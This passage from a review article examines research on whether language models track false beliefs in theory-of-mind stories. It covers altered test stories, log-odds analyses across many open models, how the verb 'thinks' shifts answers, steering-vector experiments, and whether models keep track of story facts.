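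Explaining transparency made no difference, so the models probably didn't fail because they didn't know what "transparent" means. Stating that Anna looks at the container helped, but both models still did worse than chance. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story stated that she recognizes the contents. The version in which she recognizes the label has the same structure and about the same length, so the extra sentence alone can't explain the improvement.

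GPT-4, then, mainly failed to infer that someone who looks at something knows what it is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats such errors as gaps in a model's knowledge of the world. Pi and colleagues argue that this inference is a crucial part of theory of mind. Their reading seems better, because the inference is about how a person comes to know something. The 90% also doesn't show that GPT-4 could work out Anna's belief, because the words "recognizes what is inside" very nearly state it.

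GPT-4 did infer knowledge from looking in Kosinski's control, where Sam "opens the bag and looks inside" and the story never mentions recognition. Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the control is a single story with a clearer query sentence. Still, it suggests that GPT-4 could make this inference in a familiar situation but often failed to when the container was transparent.

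### More stories, and human readers

Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes much more widely, producing 183 questions about 40 stories. On the original moved-object stories, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right. It got 83.3% right when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when objects were on top of things instead of inside them.

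An older model, text-davinci-002, did better, scoring 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top. In both versions, as in any true-belief story, a model could get every question right just by reporting the story facts. The older model also did worse than GPT-4 on the original false-belief stories, so its better scores here may partly reflect a tendency to report the facts.

The researchers suggest two reasons for GPT-4's errors. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model learns to predict surprising events, and a character who correctly sees where something is makes a dull story. Training to follow instructions may also lead a model to treat every detail as important, including a label the character can't read.

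Researchers tested 15 models on six sets of social-reasoning questions, and no model did well on every set. Some of the sets contain moved-object stories. GPT-4's accuracy was 87% on Kosinski's original stories but 52% on a set that sometimes leaves out or repeats information.

Human readers don't find all of these changes trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, confirmed that GPT models did badly on Ullman's variations, but the 757 people they tested also failed half of them. The results don't show whether people and models were following the familiar false-belief plot or overlooking physical details such as transparency. Since people do track beliefs, a wrong answer to one of these stories isn't enough to show that a model doesn't track them.

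### Results from newer models

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, still uses a failure from 2023 as an example: GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. But by 2024 at least one model got that story right. In *A T-o-M test*, an informal comparison on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". One reader commented that they had thought "chocolate" too.

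Ullman's stories may also be in newer models' training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones on the same principles, such as one about a box of toys labeled "nike shoes". They gave full, half or no credit for each written answer and its explanation, so these scores are not comparable with Ullman's probabilities. The table shows average scores for three groups of questions.

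| Model | Misleading labels and unreadable signs (8 questions) | Transparent containers and objects on top (4 questions) | Character told about the move (2 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 25% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 3 mini | 88% | 0% | 100% |

The label stories had become much easier, especially for models that reason before answering, but Claude could still make the old mistake without reasoning. In one story, Jake had put toys in the box and written the label himself, yet Claude answered that he believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

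The zeros in the middle column are harder to interpret. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. De Haan and colleagues expect him to see the flower at once, and suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. But the story never mentions Adu looking around, whereas John does look around in Ullman's version, and a reasonable reader might assume Adu goes straight to the chest. The researchers did not test people on the new stories. Claude's reasoning summary describes the story as "a classic false belief task", so the familiar plot may have contributed to the error.

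The same paper reports earlier results on a larger set of reworded moved-object stories, which suggest that the tendency to expect false beliefs persisted. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. When OpenAI's smaller o3-mini used more reasoning effort, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. More reasoning didn't always lower the true-belief score, which rose from 37% to 49% for the full o1 model.

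Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) used next-word probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*. They changed the whole setting of a story while keeping its logic. In one setting, John chooses between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a basket fifty steps away. In the other, Alex chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings were inconsistent with each other. Some inconsistency might be reasonable, though, because waiting another 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking fifty steps.

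Newer models answer the standard question almost perfectly. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models working without step-by-step reasoning correctly named a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time, but they did worse when they had to choose their own moves based on what each player knew.

Familiarity with the research can mislead a model. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice's sister moves her violin from one of four containers to another. People estimated how likely Alice was to look in the original container, and models had to predict those estimates. People's estimates averaged between 59% and 71%, but GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85%. In about half of its reasoning traces, GPT-5 cited research findings, such as 80% to 90% of people choosing the original container. Those studies typically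 used only two containers.

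## Log-odds on balanced passages, from GPT-3 to 41 open models

Kosinski's curves and Ullman's altered stories all come from two stories, one about a bag of popcorn and one about a cat. Trott and colleagues wrote 192 short passages in which the simplest shortcuts do no better than guessing. They measured the probabilities GPT-3 gave to two locations after each passage and analysed all the results together. They also gave the passages to people.

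### How log-odds work

In every passage, the main character puts an object in one place (the start location), and a second character moves it to another (the end location). The log-odds compare the probabilities of the two places:

log-odds = log P(start) − log P(end) = log [P(start) / P(end)]

Suppose David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. After "David thinks the wine is in the", an imaginary model gives "garage" a probability of 0.40 and "fridge" 0.10. The ratio is 4, and the log-odds are its natural logarithm, 1.39. Swapping the two probabilities would make the log-odds −1.39, and equal probabilities would make them 0. The log-odds should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it.

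The base of the logarithm varies between papers. OpenAI's guide converts log-probabilities back to probabilities by raising e to their power, so the GPT-3 figures use natural logarithms. Rivière and colleagues use base 2, which makes the log-odds in the wine example exactly 2. The base changes the scale of the log-odds but not their sign, so it doesn't affect which answers count as correct.

Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds always multiplies the ratio of the two places' probabilities by the same factor. For instance, adding 0.69 to natural log-odds doubles the ratio, whether the places were equally likely or one was much more likely. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each feature of a passage adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

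### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

Trott's team wrote 12 scenarios and varied four features of each. Each feature has two settings, so there are 16 versions of each scenario and 192 passages in all. The table shows each variation in the wine scenario and a shortcut it blocks.

| Feature | The two settings | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| What David knows | He is out when Marta moves the wine, or he watches her | Always naming the place where David put the wine, or always naming the place where it is now |
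| First location mentioned | Garage or fridge | Naming whichever place came first |
| Last location mentioned | Garage or fridge | Naming whichever place came last |
| Query sentence | "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the" | Choosing a place from the wording of the query alone |

The changes in order are small. In some versions David stores the wine before taking a drink from the fridge, and in others he takes the drink first. Each of the shortcuts in the table gets 96 of the 192 passages right (50%). Counting words doesn't help either, because every passage mentions both places twice.

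Associations between words, such as "wine" and "fridge", also largely cancel out, because they make the true-belief passages easier and the false-belief passages harder.

As in Kosinski's stories, a model could still rely on phrases such as "David watches" and "While David is gone" without tracking what David believes. Ruling out this shortcut requires stories like Ullman's, in which characters learn the truth in other ways.

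The researchers wrote new scenarios so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Later models might have been trained on them, since they have been public for several years. For *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn searched the published training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and did not find the scenarios. The models had probably still been trained on many other stories with the same plot.

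### GPT-3's results

GPT-3 gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages. To test for sensitivity to the character's knowledge, Trott and colleagues fitted two regressions, which are statistical formulas that predict one quantity from others. Both predicted GPT-3's log-odds from the query's wording and the order of the locations, and one also included whether the character saw the move. Including it improved the fit by 18.6 on a chi-squared scale. If the character's knowledge made no difference, the improvement would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

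Mentioning the start location first also raised the log-odds by 1.32, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 3.7 and is enough to reverse many answers. For example, a passage with log-odds of −1.00 when it mentioned the fridge first would have log-odds of 0.32 when it mentioned the garage first. The answer would change from wrong to right if David was away, and from right to wrong if he watched. A set of false-belief stories that always mentioned the start location first would therefore have made GPT-3 look better than it was. Which location the passage mentioned last had no reliable effect.

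*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reported the scores of smaller GPT-3 models on the same passages. The three smallest base models scored 51%, 46% and 48%, about the same as guessing. The largest, with roughly 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 61%. The 74.5% comes from a version of the largest model that was also trained to follow instructions, so 61% may be the fairer figure for what a system can learn from language statistics alone.

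### How the exclusions changed the human score

The researchers recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one passage, then completed the query sentence with a single word on a new page. They also answered two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end of the story.

The final analysis kept 613 people, after excluding 513 who got at least one of the two further questions wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers, and 17 who completed the query with some other word. These exclusions changed the human score a great deal.

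| Whose answers count | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 55.8% |
| Everyone who named one of the two locations | 73.1% |
| The 613 people retained | 82.7% |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 74.5% |

GPT-3 did worse than the retained group but slightly better than the group in the second row. The researchers chose the exclusion rules in advance and argue that most of the excluded people weren't paying attention. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the further questions named neither location.

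The published percentages support this explanation. They imply that people who named one of the two locations but failed the other checks were right about half the time, as they would be if they were guessing. Their answers lower the average but reveal little about how people reason about beliefs.

But the checks also remove people who read the story and lost track of the object, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge could inflate the human score. GPT-3 answered both further questions correctly for 86% of the passages, but Trott's team don't describe a similar exclusion for it. GPT-3 had an advantage too, because it could use the whole passage while completing the query, whereas people had to remember it.

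The gap of about eight percentage points is statistically significant, but its exact size depends on these choices. Even the retained participants named the wrong location about one time in six, so 100% would be the wrong standard for a model.

Half the passages are true-belief controls, so GPT-3's accuracy of 74.5% means that it favoured the start location 49 percentage points more often when the character was away than when the character watched. For the retained participants, the difference was about 65 points.

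### Whether the log-odds account for people's answers

Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's log-odds could account for people's answers, because a model can be about as accurate as people and still get different passages wrong.

Suppose two passages have the same log-odds, 0.5, but David was away in one and watched the move in the other. If the log-odds captured everything that affects people's answers, people would choose "garage" equally often in both. If instead 85% choose it when he was away and 20% when he watched, knowing what David saw improves the prediction of their answers, and the log-odds leave out something that people use.

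The actual test applied this idea to all the passages at once:

1. Predict whether each person names the start location, using GPT-3's log-odds, the query's wording and the order of the locations.
2. Add whether the character saw the move.
3. Check whether the predictions fit people's answers better than before.

The fit improved by 30.4 on the chi-squared scale, so GPT-3's log-odds did not account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people. Jones and colleagues report a value only slightly higher, 31.7, for the same effect when the regression leaves out GPT-3's log-odds. Chi-squared values measure the strength of the evidence, so the two numbers don't give the share of the human effect that GPT-3 explains, but they suggest that it is small.

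However, the extra variable could help explain people's responses even if a model responded to David's knowledge as strongly as they do. That variable records exactly whether David saw the move, whereas the log-odds also contain noise from incidental features of each scenario, such as how well "wine" goes with "fridge". The result also comes from one model, and a better model trained on the same kind of text might account for more of the human effect.

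Jones and colleagues applied the same test to three other kinds of task that depend on a character's knowledge or beliefs, and again GPT-3's predictions left part of the human pattern unexplained. In one task, a character in a cold room remarks on the temperature, and the reader has to decide whether this is a request to turn on the heater. The heater is broken, and people were less likely to see the remark as a request if the speaker knew that. GPT-3 favoured "yes" for every passage. Although it had been sensitive to whether a character saw an object move, the speaker's knowledge made no reliable difference to its log-odds in this task.

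### The replication with 41 open models

OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3 model from the original study, so nobody can repeat the test on it. In 2026, Trott and colleagues gave the 192 passages to 41 open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained networks, so anyone can run them and obtain the probability of every word.

Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew. If none were sensitive, only about two would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, and the best model scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. Rivière and colleagues describe OLMo 2 13B as a top performer in this replication, with 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3.

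Larger models were more accurate and more sensitive. The replication also included tests of seven larger models, among them versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive, with accuracies between 57.8% and 73.4%.

Models from the same family gave similar log-odds across the passages, so the 41 models provide less evidence than 41 independent models would. If one OLMo 2 model is sensitive, another is more likely to be sensitive too.

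No model accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers, which was much larger than its effect on most models' answers. The log-odds from an instruction-trained OLMo 2 13B predicted people's answers best, explaining 26% of the variation. Larger models generally predicted them better, but instruction training and the amount of training text made no significant difference after controlling for size.

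Trott and colleagues also reversed the test, checking whether a model's log-odds improved a regression that already included what the character knew. They measured improvement with the Akaike information criterion, which falls as the fit gets better and rises by 2 for each extra variable. The changes ranged from +2, where the log-odds contributed nothing, to about −8. The best models therefore captured something about people's answers beyond the effect of the character's knowledge, such as which scenarios people found harder.

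A model trained to answer questions might do worse when it has to complete a sentence instead. Rephrasing the query as a question raised the average accuracy of 21 instruction-trained models from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve, so the format explains little of the gap between models and people.

All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers left out the most advanced closed models partly because their developers disclose too little about how they were trained, which makes them a poor test of what a system can learn from text alone. The replication is therefore good evidence about small and medium-sized models, but we can infer little from it about how the best current models would score.

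### Why a sensitive model can often be wrong

Accuracy depends on whether each log-odds value is above or below zero, and sensitivity depends on whether the values reliably rise when the character misses the move. The invented example below gives the values for two models on four scenarios, each with a false-belief version (David is away) and a true-belief version (David watches).

| Scenario | Model A: away | Model A: watches | Rise | Model B: away | Model B: watches | Rise |
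|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Book | −0.2 | −1.6 | 1.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shovel | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Keys | −0.9 | −2.3 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Both models get all four true-belief passages right and one of the four false-belief passages, for an accuracy of 62.5%. Only Model A shows reliable sensitivity, because its log-odds rise by a similar amount in every scenario, while Model B's rise sharply in one and hardly change, or fall, in the others.

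Model A's mistakes come from a constant bias toward the object's actual location. Adding 1 to all its log-odds would make all eight answers correct. No single adjustment could do the same for Model B, because the values for its false-belief and true-belief passages overlap. Accuracy alone would not show this difference between the models.

Real models show the same combination. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, one of the seven larger models in the replication, was sensitive to the character's knowledge but got only 57.8% of the passages right.

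Overall accuracy can also hide a change in which passages a model gets wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the 192 passages on 17 open-weight models, including four sizes of OLMo 2. Averaging their figures over the two query sentences gives these results for the four base models:

| OLMo 2 model | False-belief passages correct | True-belief passages correct | All passages correct |
|---|---|---|---|
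| 1 billion parameters | 27% | 76% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 30% | 84% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 55% | 73% |

Overall accuracy rises steadily with model size. But the two smaller models mostly give the higher probability to the object's actual location, while the two larger ones often give it to the starting location, even when the character watched the move. The largest model scores above the retained participants' overall average on false-belief passages but near chance on the true-belief controls.

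Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may be why even larger models don't account for people's answers. Adults also found the true-belief passages somewhat harder, but the difference was much smaller. In the models, much of the imbalance depends on whether the query contains the verb "thinks".

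## How the verb "thinks" shifts the probabilities

Half of the 192 passages end with a query such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the other half with one such as "David goes to get the wine from the". Researchers call the first kind explicit, because it mentions a belief, and the second implicit, because it describes only what David does. The right answer is the same for both, so a model that relied only on what David believes would favour the same place after either query.

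Trott and colleagues found that replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" lowered GPT-3's log-odds of the start location versus the end location by 2.93, which divides the ratio of their probabilities by about 19. Overall, GPT-3 assigned more probability to the start location after "thinks" and to the end location, where the object actually was, after "goes to get". The character's knowledge reliably affected the probabilities with either wording, and the effect was larger with "goes to get".

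### Opposite errors from the same model

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 open models ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Overall, "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief ones. In their regression, a base model's odds of answering correctly are about three times as high with "thinks" as with "goes to get" when the character missed the move, but less than half as high when the character watched it.

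The table splits the accuracy of the four OLMo 2 base models by query as well as by story.

| Story and query | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |

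With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 45 of the 48 false-belief passages right, but only 9 of the 48 true-belief ones. With "goes to get", it got 26 false-belief and 43 true-belief passages right. The false-belief result is reversed in one sentence of the paper, but the paper's table and regression both show the direction given here. The 7-billion-parameter model had the opposite problem with "goes to get", favouring the object's actual location in 94 of 96 passages. The verb made almost no difference to the smallest model.

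The 13-billion-parameter model's errors are easier to understand if we count how often it favoured the start location, whether or not that was correct.

| Query | Character away | Character watches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |

"Thinks" pushes the model towards the start location in both kinds of story, which raises its accuracy in one and lowers it in the other. With both queries, the model's choices depend on what the character saw, but much less so with "thinks". Part of the reason may be that a rate of 94% leaves little room to rise.

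### What a tester would have concluded

Suppose a researcher had tested these models only on false-belief stories and only with "thinks". Both choices would be normal, because false-belief stories are the standard test and "thinks" is the plainest way to ask about a belief. The 13-billion-parameter model would have scored 93.8%, and the researcher would probably have concluded that it tracks false beliefs reliably. Scores across the four model sizes would have risen from 29% to 56%, 94% and 98%, which would have looked like an ability that develops with scale.

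True-belief controls with the same verb would have changed that conclusion. The 13-billion-parameter model scores 18.8% on them, which brings its average with "thinks" down to 56.3%, not far above guessing. Its answers are fairly close to those of a model that always names the start location.

Testing only false-belief stories with "goes to get" would also have been misleading. A researcher who did so would have reported 54.2% and concluded that the same model can't track beliefs at all, but the average for "goes to get" rises to 71.9% when the controls are included. The results for "goes to get" are the best evidence that the model takes account of what the character knows, even though its false-belief score is lower on that query.

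Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a strict score, which counts a passage as correct only if the model gets it right with both queries. This score can't be higher than the model's score on the harder query, so for the 13-billion-parameter model it is at most 54.2% on false-belief stories and 18.8% on true-belief ones.

The verb may also have contributed to GPT-3.5's failures on Ullman's altered stories. In all eight, the model gave the false-belief answer a higher probability after "believes" or "thinks" than after the query without such a verb. The two queries for each story also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

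### Why "thinks" can hint at a mistake

Linguists call "know" a factive verb, because people normally use it only when they take what follows to be true. "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" implies that Bo went, and so does "Alex doesn't know that Bo went to the store". "Think" and "believe" are non-factive, so Alex can think that Bo went to the store whether or not Bo went.

If everyone knows that Bo went, "Alex knows that Bo went" is usually a more natural way to describe Alex's state of mind than "Alex thinks that Bo went". A reader who sees "thinks" may therefore infer that the writer isn't sure whether Bo went, or knows that Bo didn't. Linguists call this inference an anti-presupposition. It is weak, and a writer can easily cancel it by adding "and Alex is right".

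Kouwenhoven's team and Trott and colleagues both offer this explanation for the models' behaviour. If "thinks" often introduces doubtful or mistaken beliefs in the training text, a model could learn to expect a contrast between what a character "thinks" and what the story has established. That expectation leads to the right answer when David missed the move and the wrong one when he watched it. The explanation is plausible, but neither study counted how often "thinks" introduces a false belief in the models' training text.

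Even if "David thinks" hints that David is mistaken, "garage" is still the wrong answer. David saw Marta put the wine in the fridge, so if he is mistaken, someone has probably moved it again since then, and he still thinks it is in the fridge. A model that favours "garage" has responded to the hint without identifying which mistake David could have made. Rivière and colleagues found that "thinks" even misled the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model about the character who had moved the object.

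"Goes to get" isn't neutral wording either. People can only get wine from where it actually is, so this query may favour the actual location even when David doesn't know about the move. Models can also give the true state of affairs when a query doesn't mention anyone's belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using stories in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is red. The models tended to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "The cup is" with "red".

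The gap between the two queries may therefore arise partly because "thinks" raises the probability of the start location and partly because "goes to get" raises the probability of the actual location. Separating these effects would require testing more wordings. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest adding "believe" and "assume", which should behave like "think" if the explanation is right. "Knows" would be a useful contrast, because it shouldn't suggest a mistake.

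### The effect on people

The results from models led Trott and colleagues to look for the same effect in the answers of the 613 people from the original study. People were also more likely to name the start location after "thinks", with odds about 2.8 times as high as after "goes to get". If half of them named it after "goes to get", for instance, about 73% would name it after "thinks".

To compare people with the 41 models, the researchers turned each model's log-odds into a choice between the two locations. They then fitted the same kind of regression to people's choices and to each model's. A negative coefficient means that the start location was less likely to be chosen with "goes to get" than with "thinks".

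| | Coefficient for "goes to get" |
|---|---|
| People | −1.02 |
| Models, median | −1.08 |
| Models, mean | −1.6 |
| Models, range | −11.67 to 1.5 |

The effect of "thinks" on people was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects, but the effect of what the character knew was larger in people than in any of the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for people's response to "thinks", but not for the full strength of their response to the character's knowledge. They suggest that a link between "thinks" and doubtful claims is a convention of word use, which a model could learn from text fairly directly. Working out what David knows requires following the events and who saw them.

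This reading is reasonable, but effects of the same size in people and models could have different causes. Larger models also tended to show stronger effects than the middle of this range suggests. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no reliable change with model size in their sample, so it is unclear how far this trend extends.

The human result also differs from the findings on children, whose answers did not differ significantly between being asked what Maxi would think and where he would look. The children answered complete questions, whereas Trott's participants had to finish a sentence, as the models did. Choosing the next word may make people pay more attention to what a writer would probably say.

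### When the pattern appears in training

The developers of OLMo 2 published copies of the models saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when the verb starts to matter. Rivière and colleagues found that in the 13-billion-parameter model, it started to matter late in the first training stage, which covered 5 trillion tokens. Accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell, while accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" suddenly rose.

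Both changes are shifts towards the start location. The model therefore seems to have become more likely to predict a mistaken belief in general, and even more so when the verb is "thinks". It could have learned to predict a false belief from the familiar plot as well as from the verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text without such stories to separate these influences.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored over 80% on a broad grammar test within its first 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the false-belief task.

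Training a model to follow instructions somewhat weakened the verb's effect. In Kouwenhoven's regression, this training closed about a third of the gap between the two queries on false-belief stories, because answers to "goes to get" improved most. Rivière and colleagues saw a similar change in the 13-billion-parameter model, whose answers to "thinks" stayed almost the same throughout post-training.

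Training models to reason had the opposite effect. The gap on false-belief stories was roughly twice as large as in base models, and accuracy on true-belief stories fell. The size of this change is uncertain, because only the OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families included reasoning versions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also measured the probabilities before the models could write out any reasoning. Still, the result resembles the earlier finding that OpenAI's o3-mini did better on false-belief questions and worse on true-belief ones when it reasoned longer.

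### Adding and subtracting a "think" vector

To test whether the difference between the queries causes the difference in the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the model's activations while leaving the text alone. They used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a post-trained model, because its answers differed sharply between the two queries. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces new activations for every token. The experiment worked as follows:

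1. Take two passages that are identical except that one ends with the "thinks" query and the other with the "goes to get" query.
2. Record the model's activations at the last token of each passage, at one of the layers from 8 to 16.
3. Subtract the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" activations. Because the story is the same, much of the information about it should cancel out.
4. Combine the differences from 11 of the 12 scenarios into a single list of numbers, the "think" vector.
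5. Run the model on passages from the twelfth scenario, and add the vector to its activations or subtract it from them.

Leaving out the scenario being tested prevents the vector from carrying information about its particular locations, such as the garage and the fridge. In symbols, the model's activations *h* become

h′ = h + λv

where *v* is the "think" vector and λ is 1 to add it or −1 to subtract it. If the vector carries the effect of the verb, adding it should push the model towards the start location, and subtracting it should push the model towards the object's actual location. The intervention had its clearest effects at layers 10 to 12.

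| Story and query | Accuracy when adding the vector | Accuracy when subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | rises | falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | falls | falls |
| True belief, "goes to get" | falls | rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | rises |

Six of the eight results fit this prediction. Adding the vector to true-belief passages that already contained "thinks" changed little, perhaps because the verb had already had most of its effect. The fall when the researchers added it to false-belief passages with "thinks" is harder to explain, because pushing the model towards the start location should have kept those answers correct. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a redundant signal may have disrupted the model.

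If so, disruption might also explain some of the other falls in accuracy. It is less likely to explain the rises, unless the model had been scoring below chance, when even random answers would raise accuracy. A random vector of the same size would be a useful comparison. The researchers also suggest asking factual questions about the stories while steering the model, which would show whether the vector affects more than answers about beliefs.

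The experiment is good evidence that the changed activations cause the changed answers, because the words of the passage stay the same. What the vector represents is less certain. It is the difference between two complete queries, so subtracting "thinks" is the same as adding "goes to get", and the vector may also carry some of the model's tendency to answer with the actual location.

Nor does the experiment show that the model ignores what David knows. A push from the verb can combine with information from the story. In this invented example, the log-odds start at −1.5, David's absence adds 2, and the word "thinks" adds another 2:

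| Query | David is away | David watches |
|---|---|---|
| "goes to get" | 0.5: garage, correct | −1.5: fridge, correct |
| "thinks" | 2.5: garage, correct | 0.5: garage, wrong |

David's absence raises the log-odds by 2 with either query, so the model is equally sensitive to it in both cases. But the model always answers "garage" after "thinks", so anyone looking only at the answers would conclude that his presence or absence had no effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues similarly write that their results do not rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs, which the verb could either help or hinder.

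*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some evidence that models can contain a signal of this kind. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, activations differ depending on whether a character's belief is out of date, and adding this difference to true-belief stories made the model attend more to the old location. The signal normally depends on the events of the story, but an intervention can override it. The "think" vector might act on a similar signal in OLMo 2. Measuring log-odds during steering, instead of accuracy alone, would show whether the vector shifts them equally in true-belief and false-belief stories or also weakens the model's response to what the character saw.

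## Whether models keep track of the facts of the story

To work out that David thinks the wine is in the garage, a reader has to follow where the wine was, where it went and whether David saw it move. Rivière and colleagues tested whether models could report facts of this kind. They took the 192 passages by Trott and colleagues and replaced the query about David's belief with four queries about the story facts. For the wine story, the results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model were as follows:

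| Query sentence | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the story, David put the wine in the | garage | better than on beliefs |
| At the end of the story, the wine was in the | fridge | better than on beliefs |
| The person who moved the wine to the fridge was | Marta | better than on beliefs |
| The person who put the wine in the garage was | David | favours Marta |

Accuracy on the first three queries generally rose earlier in training than accuracy on beliefs, and ended higher. Rivière and colleagues note that this order fits the idea that a model has to track facts before it can track beliefs about them.

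The timing is weak evidence that one ability supports the other, though, because the location queries are also easier. The query about the start nearly repeats a sentence from the story, so a model could answer it by matching similar words and copying what followed them. To check for effects of wording, the researchers also used queries that differ only in "start" and "end", and got similar results. A model that always named the same place would get only one of those two queries right, so this model distinguished the earlier location from the later one.

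The model's apparent success at naming the person who moved the wine is much weaker evidence. It favoured Marta throughout training, even when David was the right answer, and a model that always outputs "Marta" would get that query right every time. The bias remained when both queries about people used the verb "put". The sample passages end with David coming home, so a simple preference for the last name in the text doesn't explain the bias either. The model may favour Marta because an author who writes "The person who put the wine in the garage was" is usually about to reveal something, and naming David would not be surprising.

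Rivière and colleagues find it odd that a model can predict where David thinks the wine is yet can't name him as the person who put it there. But a model could make that prediction from the wine's old location and David's absence during the move, without using the fact that he put it there.

### The character who always knows

In their most informative check, the researchers kept the 192 passages as they were but changed the name in the query to that of the character who moved the object. The wine story then ends with "Marta thinks the wine is in the" or "Marta goes to get the wine from the", and the right answer is "fridge" in every version.

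At the end of its first training stage, OLMo 2 13B made two kinds of error:

- After "thinks", it gave the start location the higher probability on average. Among the other models, only the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, did the same. (Pythia is an older family, trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo 2.)
- It gave "garage" more probability relative to "fridge" when David had missed the move, although the query was about Marta.

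In the researchers' regression, the coefficient for David's knowledge was 1.35 in base-2 log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.5. The coefficient for the verb was 3.19, or a factor of about 9. (The paper's labels for the regression imply the opposite directions, but its text and graph both show the ones given here.)

The verb pushes this model towards the start location in the original queries too, so the effect of David's knowledge is more informative. Suppose the model kept a separate record for each character, such as "David: garage" and "Marta: fridge", and used only Marta's record when the query named her. What David saw would change only his record, so the answer about Marta would stay the same. The shift is therefore evidence that the model either doesn't keep separate records or doesn't always use them correctly.

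It does not fully rule out separate records, because the model might use them imperfectly. In this invented example, each answer gives three-quarters of the weight to the right character's record and one-quarter to the other's. Positive log-odds mean that the garage is the more probable answer.

| | David is away | David watches |
|---|---|---|
| David's record | 3 | −3 |
| Marta's record | −3 | −3 |
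| Answer about David | 1.5 | −3 |
| Answer about Marta | −1.5 | −3 |

In this example, the model has a correct record for Marta, yet her log-odds still rise by 1.5 when David is away. A model with no separate records could also show a rise if it had only a general signal that somebody in the story is mistaken. But that signal should shift the answers about David and Marta equally, and in the example David's answer shifts three times as far as Marta's. Comparing the two shifts in a real model would help distinguish these explanations.

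As with the original queries, phrases such as "While David is gone" might affect the answer directly. The query is also slightly strange. David has just come home wanting the wine, but the next sentence turns to what Marta thinks, and an author would have little reason to mention that if she were right. Rivière and colleagues did not give these queries to people, so we don't know whether human answers would shift in the same direction.

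### Following several objects

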